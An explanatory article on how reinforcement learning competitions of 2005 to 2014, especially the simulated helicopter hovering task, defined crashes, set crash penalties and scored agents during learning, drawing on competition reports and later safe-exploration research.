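# How reinforcement learning competitions before deep learning defined safety

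## Reinforcement learning, its competitions and the helicopter task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards, without being shown the right answer. From the mid-2000s to the mid-2010s, researchers compared their methods in a series of public competitions with shared tasks and software. Most of the tasks were games or textbook puzzles in which a mistake lost points, but in one, flying a simulated helicopter, a mistake could end in a crash. To run that task, the organisers had to define in code what counted as a crash and how bad it was, which gave the field a working definition of safe behaviour.

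AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. AI alignment is the narrower problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users actually have.

### The basic terms

Someone who has just moved to a city and cycles to work every morning is an agent in the reinforcement learning sense. The state is everything relevant to their next decision, such as the junction they have reached, the time and whether the road is icy. At each junction they choose an action, which is a street to turn into, and the reward is minus the number of minutes that street takes. One ride from home to the office is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, so a return of −25 is better than −40. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "at the bridge, go left unless it is after nine".

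Researchers write such a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), the expected reward for that step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the current state holds all the information that matters for what happens next. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and because γ = 1 in the helicopter task, a reward in the tenth minute counts as much as one in the first.

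A cyclist with a perfect map and a table of travel times would only have to plan. A reinforcement learning agent starts without knowing T or R, so it has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. For a cyclist without the map, an unfamiliar street might save five minutes, waste ten minutes once because it is a dead end, or run downhill onto a sheet of ice. A plain MDP distinguishes the ice from the dead end only by giving it a lower reward or by ending the ride there. Safe exploration means exploring while avoiding serious damage, or at least limiting the chance of it. This is difficult because the agent has to stay off the ice before it has learned where the ice is.

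### From bake-offs to competitions

Other parts of computer science already had regular contests. In *The First Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition*, which announced the 2006 event, White cited the KDD Cup in data mining, the International Planning Competition and the robot football of RoboCup as models. A reinforcement learning contest was harder to organise because each observation depends on what the agent has just done. Entrants therefore need a running program to act on, whereas in an image recognition contest they can all be given the same file of pictures. Tanner and White (2009) describe in *RL-Glue* how research groups wrote their agents and tasks in incompatible frameworks, and how repeating another group's experiment exactly was slow and sometimes impossible.

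RL-Glue, software from Richard Sutton's group at the University of Alberta, splits an experiment into four programs. The agent program contains the learning algorithm and selects actions. The environment program contains the dynamics of the task and generates observations and rewards. The experiment program sets the number of episodes and measures performance. The fourth program, RL-Glue itself, passes messages between agent and environment. Because the programs can exchange data over a network, a team could write its agent in Java, Python, Lisp, Matlab or C and connect it to an environment written in another language.

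This split also meant that the organisers defined danger. Entrants wrote the agent program, while the organisers controlled both the rule for when a helicopter had crashed, which was part of the environment program, and the rule that turned rewards into a ranking. When a helicopter crashed, the agent received only a very low reward and the episode ended.

The series grew out of workshops at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Sutton and Michael Littman organised one in 2004. The project page of Piqle, *A Java Framework for Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, lists the next, in December 2005, as "Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks and Bake-offs II". In *iCORE Annual Report 2006*, Sutton (2006) called the 2005 meeting the first benchmarking event in the field and reported that researchers from more than 30 countries had used RL-Glue to produce results for it. The organisers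 reported more than 30 teams, so "countries" is probably a mistake.

In that same report, from March 2006, Sutton expected the first proper competition to take place at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The event titled the first annual competition ended at NIPS in December and drew eight teams. White promised several new events and a pentathlon, with a prize for the agent that performed best across all five domains (the field's word for tasks or families of tasks).

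The second competition ran from November 2007 to July 2008 and attracted 21 teams. Whiteson, Tanner and White (2010), in *Report on the 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition*, say that the organisers had "fundamentally redesigned" the evaluation in order to encourage robust learning methods, which earlier competitions had not done systematically. The programme of the closing workshop in Helsinki, ICML's *Second Annual Reinforcement Learning Competition* (2008), has six events:

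- Mountain Car, a textbook problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley;
- Tetris;
- Helicopter;
- Keepaway, in which simulated footballers try to hold on to the ball;
- a real-time strategy game;
- the Polyathlon, in which one agent faces a series of arbitrary environments.

Entrants did not know everything about the tasks that would decide the ranking. The organisers generated the later, hidden rounds with scripts and parameter values that were not public until 14 July 2008, when Tanner (2008) published them in *First Dump of the Secret Code*.

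Participation peaked in 2009 at 51 teams. According to *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions* (2010), a second version of Whiteson and colleagues' abstract, the 2009 competition kept the new evaluation framework and the helicopter task but changed the other events. Wingate, Diuk and colleagues presented the results at ICML in *Workshop Summary* (2009), after which the series stopped.

The competition returned in 2013 "after a four year hiatus", as Guangliang Li of the University of Amsterdam wrote in *Deadline extended*, a call for participation (Li, 2013). The domains came out on 1 April, the competition closed on 3 June, and the workshop took place in Atlanta on 20 and 21 June. Li lists preventing further hiatuses among the aims and promises an annual event from then on.

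The organisers planned the next competition for late 2014. Researchers could download its tasks, but it is unclear whether teams ever competed on them for a final result. *Helicopter Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hayat's student project at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, used the 2014 helicopter simulator and mentions three domains. It gives no ranking of 2014 entrants, and the earlier helicopter entries in its bibliography date from 2009 and 2013.

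The competitions' stated aims did not include safety. White wanted to "drive research progress", Whiteson and colleagues wanted robust methods, and the aim in Li's call was an unbiased and transparent comparison of algorithms. A task is also not dangerous just because an episode can end early. A game of Tetris ends when the pieces reach the top, but few people would call a bad Tetris player unsafe. The helicopter task was different because it was based on real aircraft.

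### The real helicopters

Hovering a helicopter is harder than it looks because every control disturbs something that another control has to correct. *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, by Ng, Kim and colleagues, describes this chain of corrections. The engine turns the main rotor one way, so the body of the helicopter tends to spin the other way. A tail rotor stops the spin by blowing air sideways, but this also pushes the helicopter sideways, so it has to tilt slightly to avoid drifting.

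The helicopter has four controls. Two cyclic pitch controls tilt the plane of the main rotor, one forwards and backwards and the other left and right, and the helicopter accelerates in the direction of the tilt. The main rotor's collective pitch control changes the angle of all its blades, which changes the upward thrust. A similar control on the tail rotor sets its sideways thrust, which turns the nose.

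Two projects showed that a learned policy could control a real helicopter. *Autonomous Helicopter Control using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods* (Bagnell and Schneider, 2001) describes flying an autonomous helicopter with a controller found by a learning algorithm. Its abstract cites earlier work in which algorithms that maximised average reward over the possible models of a system, rather than relying on one best guess, gave "safer and more robust controllers". On this view, danger comes from being wrong about how the machine behaves.

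Ng and colleagues followed in 2003 with work on a Yamaha R-50, a helicopter about 3.6 metres long that cost about $70,000. They recorded a human pilot flying it for a few minutes, used 339 seconds of the data to fit a statistical model, and held back another 140 seconds to test it. The model predicted how the helicopter would move in the next fiftieth of a second from its current state and controls. They then searched for a good policy inside the model, without flying the real helicopter.

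The model includes random disturbances, so the same policy gets a different return each time it flies, and one policy may outperform another only by chance. The team's algorithm, PEGASUS, draws all the random numbers in advance and reuses them for every policy. Each policy then faces the same disturbances and has a fixed return, so ordinary hill climbing works. It changes the policy's weights a little and keeps the change if the return rises. Each evaluation averaged 30 simulated flights of 35 seconds. On its first real flight, the resulting policy kept the R-50 stable, and it held position more steadily than the licensed pilot the team compared it with.

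Here safety depended on checks made before take-off. Because of the danger and expense, Ng and colleagues wanted to be reasonably confident that a controller that succeeded in simulation would also be safe in real life, and they spent much of their effort checking whether the real helicopter ever strayed outside the model's error bars. An earlier attempt to fly this helicopter with a learning algorithm had worked in simulation but failed on the actual machine. The agent still did all its trial and error in simulation, where a crash wasted only computing time.

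### The competition's version

The competition also used a simulated helicopter, but it modeled a different aircraft, the XCell Tempest, using data from real flights. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford used this radio-controlled model in later work. (Ng himself led a discussion at the 2008 workshop.) In the competition's test, however, the simulator stood in for the real machine, so entrants could not treat it as a place to practice. The agent had to learn while flying it, without a pilot to demonstrate, and whatever happened during learning counted toward the score.

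An episode lasts ten simulated minutes. The agent makes ten decisions a second, or 6,000 in all, and each decision sets the four controls to values between −1 and 1. Before each one it receives twelve numbers: the helicopter's velocity, position, rate of rotation and orientation, each along three axes. The helicopter starts exactly at the target point, and the task is to stay there. The reward at each step is

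r = −(s₁² + s₂² + … ),

where each s is the distance of one of the state variables from its target value. A perfect hover earns zero and everything else is negative. Because of the squares, one large error costs more than several small ones: being two metres off costs four times as much as being one metre off. If the helicopter goes beyond fixed limits, the episode ends as a crash and the agent takes a large penalty.

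When Hayat let an agent pick its controls at random, the helicopter crashed within two to seven decisions, less than a second of flight. An agent that explores by trying arbitrary actions, the simplest textbook method, would therefore hardly ever get past the first second. Hayat describes the goal of the task as "to be able to safely control the helicopter", whereas the organisers' announcements don't describe it in terms of safety.

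The organisers had to make five choices to give "safety" a definite meaning: what counts as failure, how heavily it is penalised, when the agent's mistakes count toward its score, what conditions it flies in, and what help it has at the start.

A simulated helicopter cannot break, so the environment program has to define failure, and its definition may have little to do with hitting the ground. In the model of Ng and colleagues, the helicopter had "crashed" when a matrix in the calculation became impossible to invert reliably, and the simulation then stopped with a reward of −50,000. This is a sensible way to keep a policy out of regions where the model cannot make predictions, but it tests for a numerical problem that is only indirectly related to the state of the aircraft.

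The task's designers have to set a separate penalty for crashing, because the reward is never positive and the agent loses points for every further second in the air. Without that penalty, a clumsy agent could score better by crashing at once than by wobbling around the target for ten minutes, and an agent trained to maximise return would learn to crash.

When a contest counts penalties matters as much as how large they are. Suppose one agent crashes fifty times and then hovers perfectly, while another never crashes but never hovers very well. The first agent wins if only the finished policy is scored. If the score is the total reward from the first episode onwards, the second may win, depending on the length of the run and the size of the crash penalty.

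How much an agent can know in advance depends on the conditions. In still air, a team could perfect one policy before submitting it, and the agent would not need to explore. From 2008 the organisers added wind that differed from one test to the next, so a policy that suited one test could do badly in another.

An agent that begins with random controls crashes the helicopter in under a second. The organisers gave every team a simple controller that kept it in the air from the start, though not very close to the target. Starting with such a controller can nearly eliminate the problem of crashing.

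## What counted as a crash and what it cost

The competition's simulator counted a flight as a crash and ended it as soon as any of four quantities went out of bounds. García and Fernández list the limits in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), where they used the 2009 helicopter task to test their own learning method.

| Quantity | Crash limit | Points lost per decision with all three axes at the limit |
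|---|---|---|
| Position | more than 20 m from the target | 1,200 |
| Velocity | more than 5 m/s along any main axis | 75 |
| Rate of rotation | more than 4π radians (two full turns) per second around any main axis | 474 |
| Orientation | more than π/6 radians (30 degrees) from the target orientation | under 0.1 |

The right-hand column follows from the reward, which is minus the sum of the squared errors. The position entry, for instance, is 3 × 20² = 1,200. The entries add up to about 1,749, so the worst possible reward for a single decision is about −1,749.

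A helicopter crashes in this task when it leaves a set region around a steady hover, which Hayat accurately describes as moving too far from equilibrium. The table gives the limits of that region, and none of them refers to the ground. A helicopter that climbs 21 metres above its target has crashed, and so has one that drifts sideways at the speed of a bicycle.

The reward also barely penalizes tilt directly, even though a tilt of more than 30 degrees ends the flight. The simulator describes orientation with a quaternion, which encodes a rotation in a few numbers between −1 and 1. The tilt penalty depends on the squares of the relevant numbers, which add up to only 0.07 at 30 degrees. The agent does get some warning, because a tilted helicopter accelerates and soon loses points for speed and drift.

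For their real helicopter, Ng and colleagues had weighted each squared term so that all the terms were roughly the same size, and had penalised large control movements to make the flying smooth. The competition's formula has no such weights or control penalty. It adds squared metres directly to squared radians per second, so position accounts for more than two thirds of the penalty for the worst possible step.

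### Why crashing needed a price

A crash after t of the 6,000 decisions in an episode costs the agent

penalty = −1,749 × (6,000 − t).

An agent that crashes scores as if it had spent the rest of the ten minutes in the worst state the simulator allows.

Without the penalty, a helicopter that crashed at once could have scored better than one that hovered well for the full ten minutes. If it lost all its lift at the start, it would pass the 5 m/s limit in just over half a second, ignoring air resistance. The squared errors on the way down add up to about 55, for a return of −55. A University of Amsterdam team that entered the contest in 2008 and 2009 built a method that averaged −216 over a full ten minutes of hovering in changing wind.

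The penalty ensures that crashing never scores better than flying on, however badly, because a helicopter in the air can lose at most 1,749 points per decision. The margin is very large. To lose that many points on every decision, a helicopter would have to stay at the limits of position, velocity and rotation on all three axes at once, but a helicopter moving outwards at 5 m/s from the edge of the permitted box leaves it immediately.

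A fixed crash penalty, like the 50,000 points that Ng and colleagues deducted in their much shorter simulated flights, would not have given this guarantee. In the competition's ten-minute task, the safe but imprecise controller that García and Fernández started from averaged −78,036 points per episode. With a fixed penalty of 50,000, an agent with no better controller would have scored about 28,000 points more per episode by crashing at once.

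Any large crash penalty makes learning harder, because it creates a sudden drop in the quantity that the learning algorithm maximizes. A tiny change in a policy's weights can turn a simulated flight that barely survives into a crash. Ng and colleagues report that their estimates of the slope were sometimes numerically unstable, and that the jump between "crash" and "not crash" made this worse. Their penalty was 50,000 points, while the competition's could be over ten million.

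### The same accident at different prices

The penalty for a crash at the start of an episode is 6,000 × 1,749, or about 10.5 million points. The penalty for a physically identical crash with 100 decisions left, which is ten seconds of flight, is about 175,000 points, one-sixtieth as much.

The formula penalizes early and late crashes differently because it measures lost flying time. Damage cannot explain the difference, since a real helicopter costs as much to replace after a crash in the tenth minute as in the first, and the simulator starts every episode with an intact one.

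An agent could exploit this by flying conservatively for nine minutes and fifty seconds and trying an untested policy in the last ten seconds. Ten seconds is too short to show whether a policy can cope with a full flight, but it is long enough to expose the really bad ones, given that Hayat's random agent crashed in under a second. The agent would have to count its own decisions, because the twelve numbers it receives do not include the time. Strictly speaking, those numbers are therefore not a complete Markov state, since the penalty for the next mistake depends on the time remaining.

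### How often a good pilot could crash

Even with such a large penalty, an agent can benefit from taking some risk, because its score is a sum over many episodes and a small advantage in each can outweigh an occasional crash.

The Amsterdam team compared two of its methods on the 2009 version of the task. The bold method started with several controllers, each tuned in advance to a different wind pattern, tested them in flight and kept whichever did best. The cautious method used flight data to build a model of the helicopter and tuned its controllers in that model. Each method flew 80 runs. In runs without a crash, the bold method scored an average of −216 per episode, against −448 for the cautious one. But it crashed in about 10% of its runs, while the cautious method never crashed.

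A contest run lasted 1,000 episodes, so the trade-off works out as follows:

- advantage of the bold method in a run without a crash: 1,000 × (448 − 216) = 232,000 points;
- cost of one immediate crash: about 10,500,000 points;
- break-even crash rate: 232,000 / 10,500,000, or about 2.2% of runs.

If the bold method's crashes came early, its 10% crash rate was more than four times the rate at which it would have broken even. The penalty for a crash with 1,328 decisions left, or two minutes and thirteen seconds of flight, was ten times the bold method's advantage. A method that crashed in one run out of ten would therefore have broken even if every crash came at that point, and come out ahead if they all came later.

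Per flight, the break-even rate is one immediate crash in about 45,000 episodes, or 7,500 hours in the air. That is demanding, and it is also very hard to check. Eighty runs without a crash do not establish that the cautious method is below 2.2%: a method that crashed in 3.7% of runs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through eighty unharmed. (In informal tests the team found that controllers tuned inside a model did crash occasionally, about 0.5% of the time.)

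All of this concerns the average score, but a contest ranks entrants, and over a few test runs the method with the better expected score may not win. Suppose the bold method crashes immediately in exactly 2.2% of runs, so that on average it does no better than a cautious rival that never crashes. Over twenty runs, as in 2009, it has a 64% chance of avoiding a crash and therefore winning. An entrant who cared only about first place could accept a crash rate of up to about 3.4% and still have even odds of winning. The Amsterdam team, which lost the 2009 title because of one crash, suggested instead that entrants may sometimes want a method with a lower average score and less variation. Which approach is better depends on the number of runs and on how much the methods' scores differ in runs without a crash.

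In one case from García and Fernández's helicopter experiments, the method that crashed more scored higher. Over 5,000 episodes, the method that had won the 2009 contest totalled −71.3 million points, while their own method totalled −75.7 million despite crashing far less often. More cautious settings of their method never crashed but scored much worse, with the best totalling −180 million.

The size of the crash penalty in those experiments is uncertain. The same paper describes a very poor starting policy that crashed in nearly every episode and still averaged −108,548. Under the competition's penalty, that average would mean the policy typically crashed in the last six seconds of a ten-minute flight. A smaller penalty is the likelier explanation, and if so, the comparison is weak evidence of how the winner would have fared under the official one.

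### A penalty too large for the statistics

The Amsterdam team later ran into another consequence of the ten-million-point crash. It had built a harder version of the task, in which the helicopter's physical behaviour varied from test to test, and it wanted a policy that would crash as rarely as possible across all variants. It searched for one by artificial evolution, generating 50 candidate policies, keeping the best 20 as parents of the next generation, and repeating the process. Because a candidate might do well on one simulated helicopter and crash the next, each needed several trial flights, and the team wanted to use no more than necessary.

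It adapted the selection race. After each round of flights, the algorithm computes a confidence interval for every candidate's average return. A candidate is accepted into the top 20 once the lower end of its interval is above the upper ends of at least 30 others, and rejected once its upper end is below the lower ends of at least 20 others. Only the undecided candidates fly again, up to ten flights each.

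The usual way to compute such an interval is Hoeffding's inequality. If every return lies between a worst value b and a best value a, then with probability at least δ the true average lies within

c = (a − b) × √( ln(2 / (1 − δ)) / 2t )

of the average observed over t flights. The attraction of the formula is that it assumes nothing about how the returns are distributed between a and b, so it allows for rare disasters that have not happened yet. The price is that the width of the interval is proportional to the whole range.

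Scores in the helicopter task range from about −10 million for an immediate crash to 0 for a perfect hover. With a range that wide, ten flights give a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 4.3 million points, while good policies differ by a few hundred. Separating two policies 232 points apart, as the bold and cautious methods are, would take about 14 billion flights of each. The team found that the race never selects or discards a policy.

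The team switched to a Bayesian interval, which assumes the returns follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and bases its width on the observed variation. These intervals are far narrower than the earlier ones. The team acknowledged that the returns need not be normal, but reported that with the same number of simulated flights, the method found better policies than giving every candidate a fixed number of trials.

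Still, the assumption that returns follow a bell curve fails in the case that matters for safety, a policy that rarely crashes. If a policy crashes once in a hundred flights, ninety-nine of its returns sit close together and one lies millions of points away. Such a policy has a 90% chance of completing ten flights without a crash. Its observed returns then vary little, so its interval is narrow, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from a policy that never crashes. Hoeffding's interval allows for a crash that hasn't been observed, which makes it too wide to be useful here.

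The same difficulty appears in a smaller repair. In the published version of the race, the algorithm updates an interval only when new data make it tighter. Suppose a candidate has two similar flights and then a terrible one. The first two produce a tight interval with a high lower bound. The third lowers the average, but because it would also widen the interval, the algorithm keeps the old bound. The candidate's average is now below its lower bound, and it may still be selected as a parent because of its first two flights. The team changed the rule so that every flight updates the bounds.

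### What failure cost in other tasks

Pole balancing, one of the oldest problems in reinforcement learning, has no crash penalty. The agent moves a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on it. In García and Fernández's version, each step earns between 0 and 1 points, with more for an upright pole and a centred cart. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if the pole leans more than twelve degrees or the cart strays more than 2.4 metres from the centre. Since the rewards are never negative, an agent that fails early only misses the points it would have earned.

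This rule is equivalent to the helicopter task's, though it looks like the opposite. If every decision in the helicopter task earned 1,749 more points, so that the worst possible step earned 0, and there were no crash penalty, every return would rise by the same 10.5 million, whether or not the helicopter crashed. The ranking of policies would not change. The competition's penalty depends on the time left because it reproduces the reward an agent would lose by ending early if rewards were positive. The difference between the tasks is scale. In pole balancing, an agent that fails loses at most 1 point per remaining step, and a good step earns nearly that much. In the helicopter task, an agent that crashes loses 1,749 points per remaining step, while a good step loses a few hundredths of a point.

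The milder scale makes failures easy to overlook. García and Fernández's hand-made safe controller for the pole averaged 9,292 points per episode. A policy that imitated it by storing examples let the pole fall or ran the cart off its track in most episodes, yet its average score was only 13% lower, at 8,055.

Hayat also changed the helicopter task to reward the agent for doing well. He replaced each reward r with exp(r/r₀), where r₀ is a constant, so a perfect hover earns 1 point and any very large loss becomes nearly 0. His agent learned better with this reward. But a crash no longer carries a significant penalty of its own, and the agent is discouraged from crashing by the loss of future points, at most 1 per decision. Newer tutorials also tend to reward good performance. In *Training a drone hover policy with RL*, from the documentation of the physics simulator Genesis World, a drone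 earns reward for reaching a target point and staying there, and a crash ends the fifteen-second episode early.

In Puddle World, another textbook task, danger is a matter of degree. The agent crosses a square to reach a goal in one corner and loses extra points for every step it spends in a puddle, more in the middle than at the edge. It can always walk out again, and a short cut through the edge may be the right decision.

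In the car-parking task that García and Fernández used, the agent steers a car around an obstacle and into a garage. The penalty for a collision is small. The agent loses 1 point for hitting a wall or the obstacle and 0.1 for every other step on the way, and it earns up to 10 points for parking, depending on how well the car is centred. Each step lasts half a second, so the collision penalty equals that for five extra seconds of driving, but the agent also loses whatever it would have earned by parking.

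The penalty for a collision was small enough that collisions were well worth risking. The safe controller that García and Fernández designed took a longer path around the obstacle and averaged 4.75 points per attempt. The highest-scoring setting of their learning method found a shorter path and averaged 6.1, but it hit something in 79 of 500 attempts, or nearly one in six. They also tested an older method that let the user choose how much weight to give reward relative to risk. It performed best when the weight was on reward, but with that setting the car consistently drove into the wall.

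Few people would accept a parking assistant that hits something on every sixth attempt, and García and Fernández did not propose one. They plotted failures separately from reward and left researchers to choose between the two. The example still shows that the effect of a negative reward for a collision depends on its size relative to everything else the agent can gain or lose.

### A test for crash penalties

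In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure from that observation. They collected 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and examined the reward functions of ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers for details missing from the papers. They obtained enough information to do calculations for nine of the ten.

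They first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car. Under seven of the nine reward functions, however, the car that crashes scores higher, because the points it earns for driving the first half outweigh the penalty for crashing. The helicopter task had the same problem with the signs reversed, since its agent was losing points and an early crash would have saved it from further losses.

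For the remaining two, and for reward functions in general, they asked how much risk of a crash would make driving exactly as good as staying at home. Let G be the return of a trip and p the probability that it succeeds. The indifference point is the p that solves

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

To make the answer easier to interpret, they converted it into a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip.

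The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is there because the car that crashes has completed half of its trip. Suppose a made-up reward function gives 100 points for a successful ten-kilometre trip, 0 for staying parked and −200 for a crash. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when p is two thirds, which means two successful trips per crash, or one collision every 25 kilometres. An agent trained on this reward should drive whenever it expects to travel more than 25 kilometres per collision.

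The nine published reward functions were not much stricter. Knox and colleagues compared them with a rough estimate of the crash risk for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, calculated by multiplying the normal risk for that age group by 37. Even the strictest function would give a favorable score to a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards should not apply to it.

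Researchers set such low penalties because an agent that has just started to learn drives terribly. If the penalty for a collision is as high as it should be, the agent may learn that staying parked is better than driving at its current skill level, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but don't think it justifies a permanently low penalty. A researcher can begin with a reasonably good policy, as the helicopter organisers did. Or the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the agent improves, with the true value recorded separately from the start. They object to choosing the penalty by trial and error until the agent learns something that looks satisfactory. All eight teams that described their design process to them had worked that way.

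They suggest expressing everything in money as one principled way to set the number. Crashes, fuel and passengers' time would then share a unit, and nobody would have to invent weights for them. Government agencies already do this for small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

A realistic penalty, however, brings back the statistical problem from the helicopter task. In the made-up example, where a ten-kilometre trip earns 100 points, the crash penalty must be about 10 million points to require a million kilometres between collisions. That is nearly as large as the penalty for an immediate helicopter crash, and the average return again depends on an event so rare that a test of ordinary length will probably miss it. But a penalty small enough for convenient training and testing gives good scores to drivers whom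 no one would let on the road.

The same test works on the helicopter task with a substitute for the safe option. That option needs a predictable result, and a helicopter that starts in mid-air can't stay parked, so the nearest equivalent is a controller that reliably avoids crashing. If that controller scores −78,036 per flight, like the one García and Fernández started from, an agent that otherwise scores −216 can crash immediately in one flight out of 135, or about every 22 hours in the air, and still match it. If the safe controller scores −448, like the Amsterdam team's cautious method, the figure is the one in 45,000 given earlier. The crash penalty is the same in both cases, but the acceptable crash rate falls more than three-hundredfold because the second controller hovers better.

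## Scoring agents while they learn, in unfamiliar winds

These break-even rates assume that a crash counts against the agent whenever it happens, which was not the case in the first competitions. In 2005 the organisers did not separate training from testing, so a team could report results on tasks it had already practised. In 2006 they gave each agent a period of free exploration during the test and ignored the reward it earned there. Later competitions used an online score, which counts all the reward an agent earns in testing, starting with its first action.

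The competition software could handle either rule. White (2006), in *A Standard Benchmarking System for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short program that scores an agent on Mountain Car by averaging its returns over 1,000 episodes, including the early ones, when it still performs badly. He also describes a procedure borrowed from supervised learning, in which a program is trained on labelled examples and then tested on new ones. The agent practises for a fixed time, the experiment program signals it to freeze its policy, and then scoring starts. This score leaves out any damage the agent does during practice, though White points out that it does measure how efficiently the agent explored, since an agent that wasted its practice time will have a poor policy when it is frozen.

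With an online score, exploring loses points even when nothing crashes, because the agent flies some episodes with a policy worse than the best it has found. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on the length of the run. Suppose an agent starts with the safe controller used by García and Fernández, which lost about 78,000 points per episode, and could learn to hover almost perfectly. Over 1,000 episodes it could gain about 78 million points, enough to offset seven immediate crashes. Over 100 episodes the gain would not offset one. An agent scored online can therefore still benefit from learning by crashing if the run is long enough, and the organisers made crashes matter less or more, relative to what an agent could gain, whenever they lengthened or shortened the runs.

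### Training, proving and testing

According to an announcement on the machine learning blog hunch.net, teams in the 2008 competition would receive the training software on 1 November 2007 and have to submit results by 1 July 2008. In the training phase, they practised on a few sample tasks on their own computers, with no limit on simulated crashes. In the proving phase, their agents faced hidden tasks, and the organisers published the scores on a leaderboard. The testing phase used another set of hidden tasks to decide the ranking.

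Tanner, one of the organisers, later explained how they kept the last two phases separate in Tetris. They generated a numbered series of hidden tasks, then used tasks 0 to 9 for proving and tasks 50 to 59, which he called "unspoiled", for testing. A team that had tuned its agent to the leaderboard therefore knew nothing specific about the final tasks. The leaderboard also used cumulative reward, so exploring during proving lowered an agent's score too, but only on the leaderboard.

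An agent could not undo a mistake during a test. RL-Glue had functions for saving a task's state and returning to it later, but only the experiment program could call them. With access to them, a helicopter agent could have tried a risky manoeuvre, crashed, and gone back to the moment before. Tanner wondered in 2008 whether the restriction was a flaw, because the related functions for random numbers were partly meant to let agents sample the same situation repeatedly. But the restriction is essential for a test of safe exploration.

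Computing time, on the other hand, did not affect the score. The organisers set no limits on it, and Tanner said that entrants could use "a supercomputer or a laptop". Sam Sarjant, who had entered the Tetris event, found this out too late. He had built a version of his agent that he expected to play better, but it was about 119 times slower, and he had not submitted it. A simulated helicopter waits in mid-air while the agent computes, and an agent could also compute for an hour between flights without losing a point. A real helicopter would allow such a pause between flights, but not during one.

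### Why one task was not enough

Hiding the final tasks helps only if they differ from the practice tasks. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, who had helped to organise the 2008 competition, explained the reasoning behind its design in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* (2009). They were concerned about method overfitting, a term they took from a 1998 paper by Falkenauer. Ordinary overfitting happens when a program learns the quirks of its training data, whereas method overfitting happens when a researcher fits the learning method itself to a particular problem. For instance, the researcher might try hundreds of learning rates and exploration strategies and report the combination that did best.

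Their extreme example is an agent for Mountain Car that uses the best possible policy from the first episode and never changes it. Researchers already know that policy, so the agent is easy to write, and no other agent can beat it. By the usual standard it would be an excellent learning method, although it cannot learn.

Whiteson and colleagues think the need for retuning matters more in reinforcement learning than elsewhere. If a supervised learning method needs new settings for every problem, finding them takes only computing time. A reinforcement learning agent has to try bad settings in the task itself, and the reward it loses counts. They conclude that an algorithm that needs this "has failed in a fundamental way". In the helicopter task, trying bad settings means crashing. A tuned agent may avoid crashing in its test because it crashed hundreds of times in its designer's simulator,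 and it may need to crash as many times again when the conditions change.

Their remedy was to score agents on a generalized domain. Formally this is a pair

G = ⟨Θ, P⟩,

where Θ is a set of tasks and P is a probability distribution over them. For each test run the organisers draw one task θ from P and do not tell the agent which one it is. With n runs, the final score is

score = (1/n) × (total reward on θ₁ + … + total reward on θₙ).

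A cyclist facing this kind of test would have to commute in a series of unfamiliar towns. A memorised route would be useless, but knowing how towns are usually laid out would help.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues tested the idea in a later paper, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. They compared three versions of a learning method that divides the range of each measurement into cells and learns a value for each cell. One version was given the correct range for every task, one used a single range wide enough for all the tasks, and one adjusted its range as it went along. They ran each version on 100 new variants of three textbook problems. The adjusting version clearly beat the one with the single wide range and came close to the one given the correct ranges. It would have had no advantage on one familiar task, because a researcher could have typed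 in the right range. They acknowledge choosing the variations to favour the adjusting version. The experiment shows that a generalized domain can reward adaptation, but not whether a particular contest does.

### The 2008 helicopter and its winner

In the 2008 helicopter task, only the wind varied. The organisers drew its speed along each of two horizontal axes evenly from −5 to 5 metres per second, so the strongest possible wind was about 7 m/s, a moderate breeze. The wind stayed constant for a whole run. The agent could not observe it directly and had to infer it from how the helicopter drifted.

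The organisers kept the distribution of winds secret but released ten samples for training. The final test had 15 runs, each with its own wind and 1,000 episodes. That adds up to 15,000 flights, or 2,500 hours in the air.

The team from the University of Amsterdam used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that flew the helicopter. Each network was a formula with many adjustable weights that turned the helicopter's measurements into settings for the four controls. Evolving a good network for a single wind took tens of thousands of episodes, far more than the 1,000 in a test run, and many of the candidates flew badly or crashed. The team therefore evolved one specialised policy for each of the ten training winds in advance.

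Whether those policies were safe in other winds depended on the structure of the network. The simplest networks, which connected the measurements directly to the controls, frequently crashed in winds other than their own. The team also used a more elaborate structure that human experts had designed for an earlier helicopter project. They flew each of the ten best policies of this kind ten times in each of the ten winds, and none of the 1,000 flights crashed. But the policies performed about ten times worse on average outside their own winds.

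That result made a very simple strategy possible. In each test run, the Amsterdam agent flew one episode with each of its ten policies, then used the best one for the other 990. It explored in only 1% of its episodes, and only with policies that had already survived a range of winds. All it learned during a run was which of the ten policies to use.

Ten policies were enough because the winds did not differ much. If ten points fall at random in a square 10 m/s wide, the next random point is on average a little under 2 m/s from the nearest of them. For most test winds, the team had already evolved a policy in a similar wind.

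### Three crashes in 15,000 flights

Six entries completed the test. Amsterdam won, and every rival lost at least a hundred times as much reward. Crashes alone do not explain the gap, because the only rival that never crashed also lost that much. Amsterdam also hovered far more precisely.

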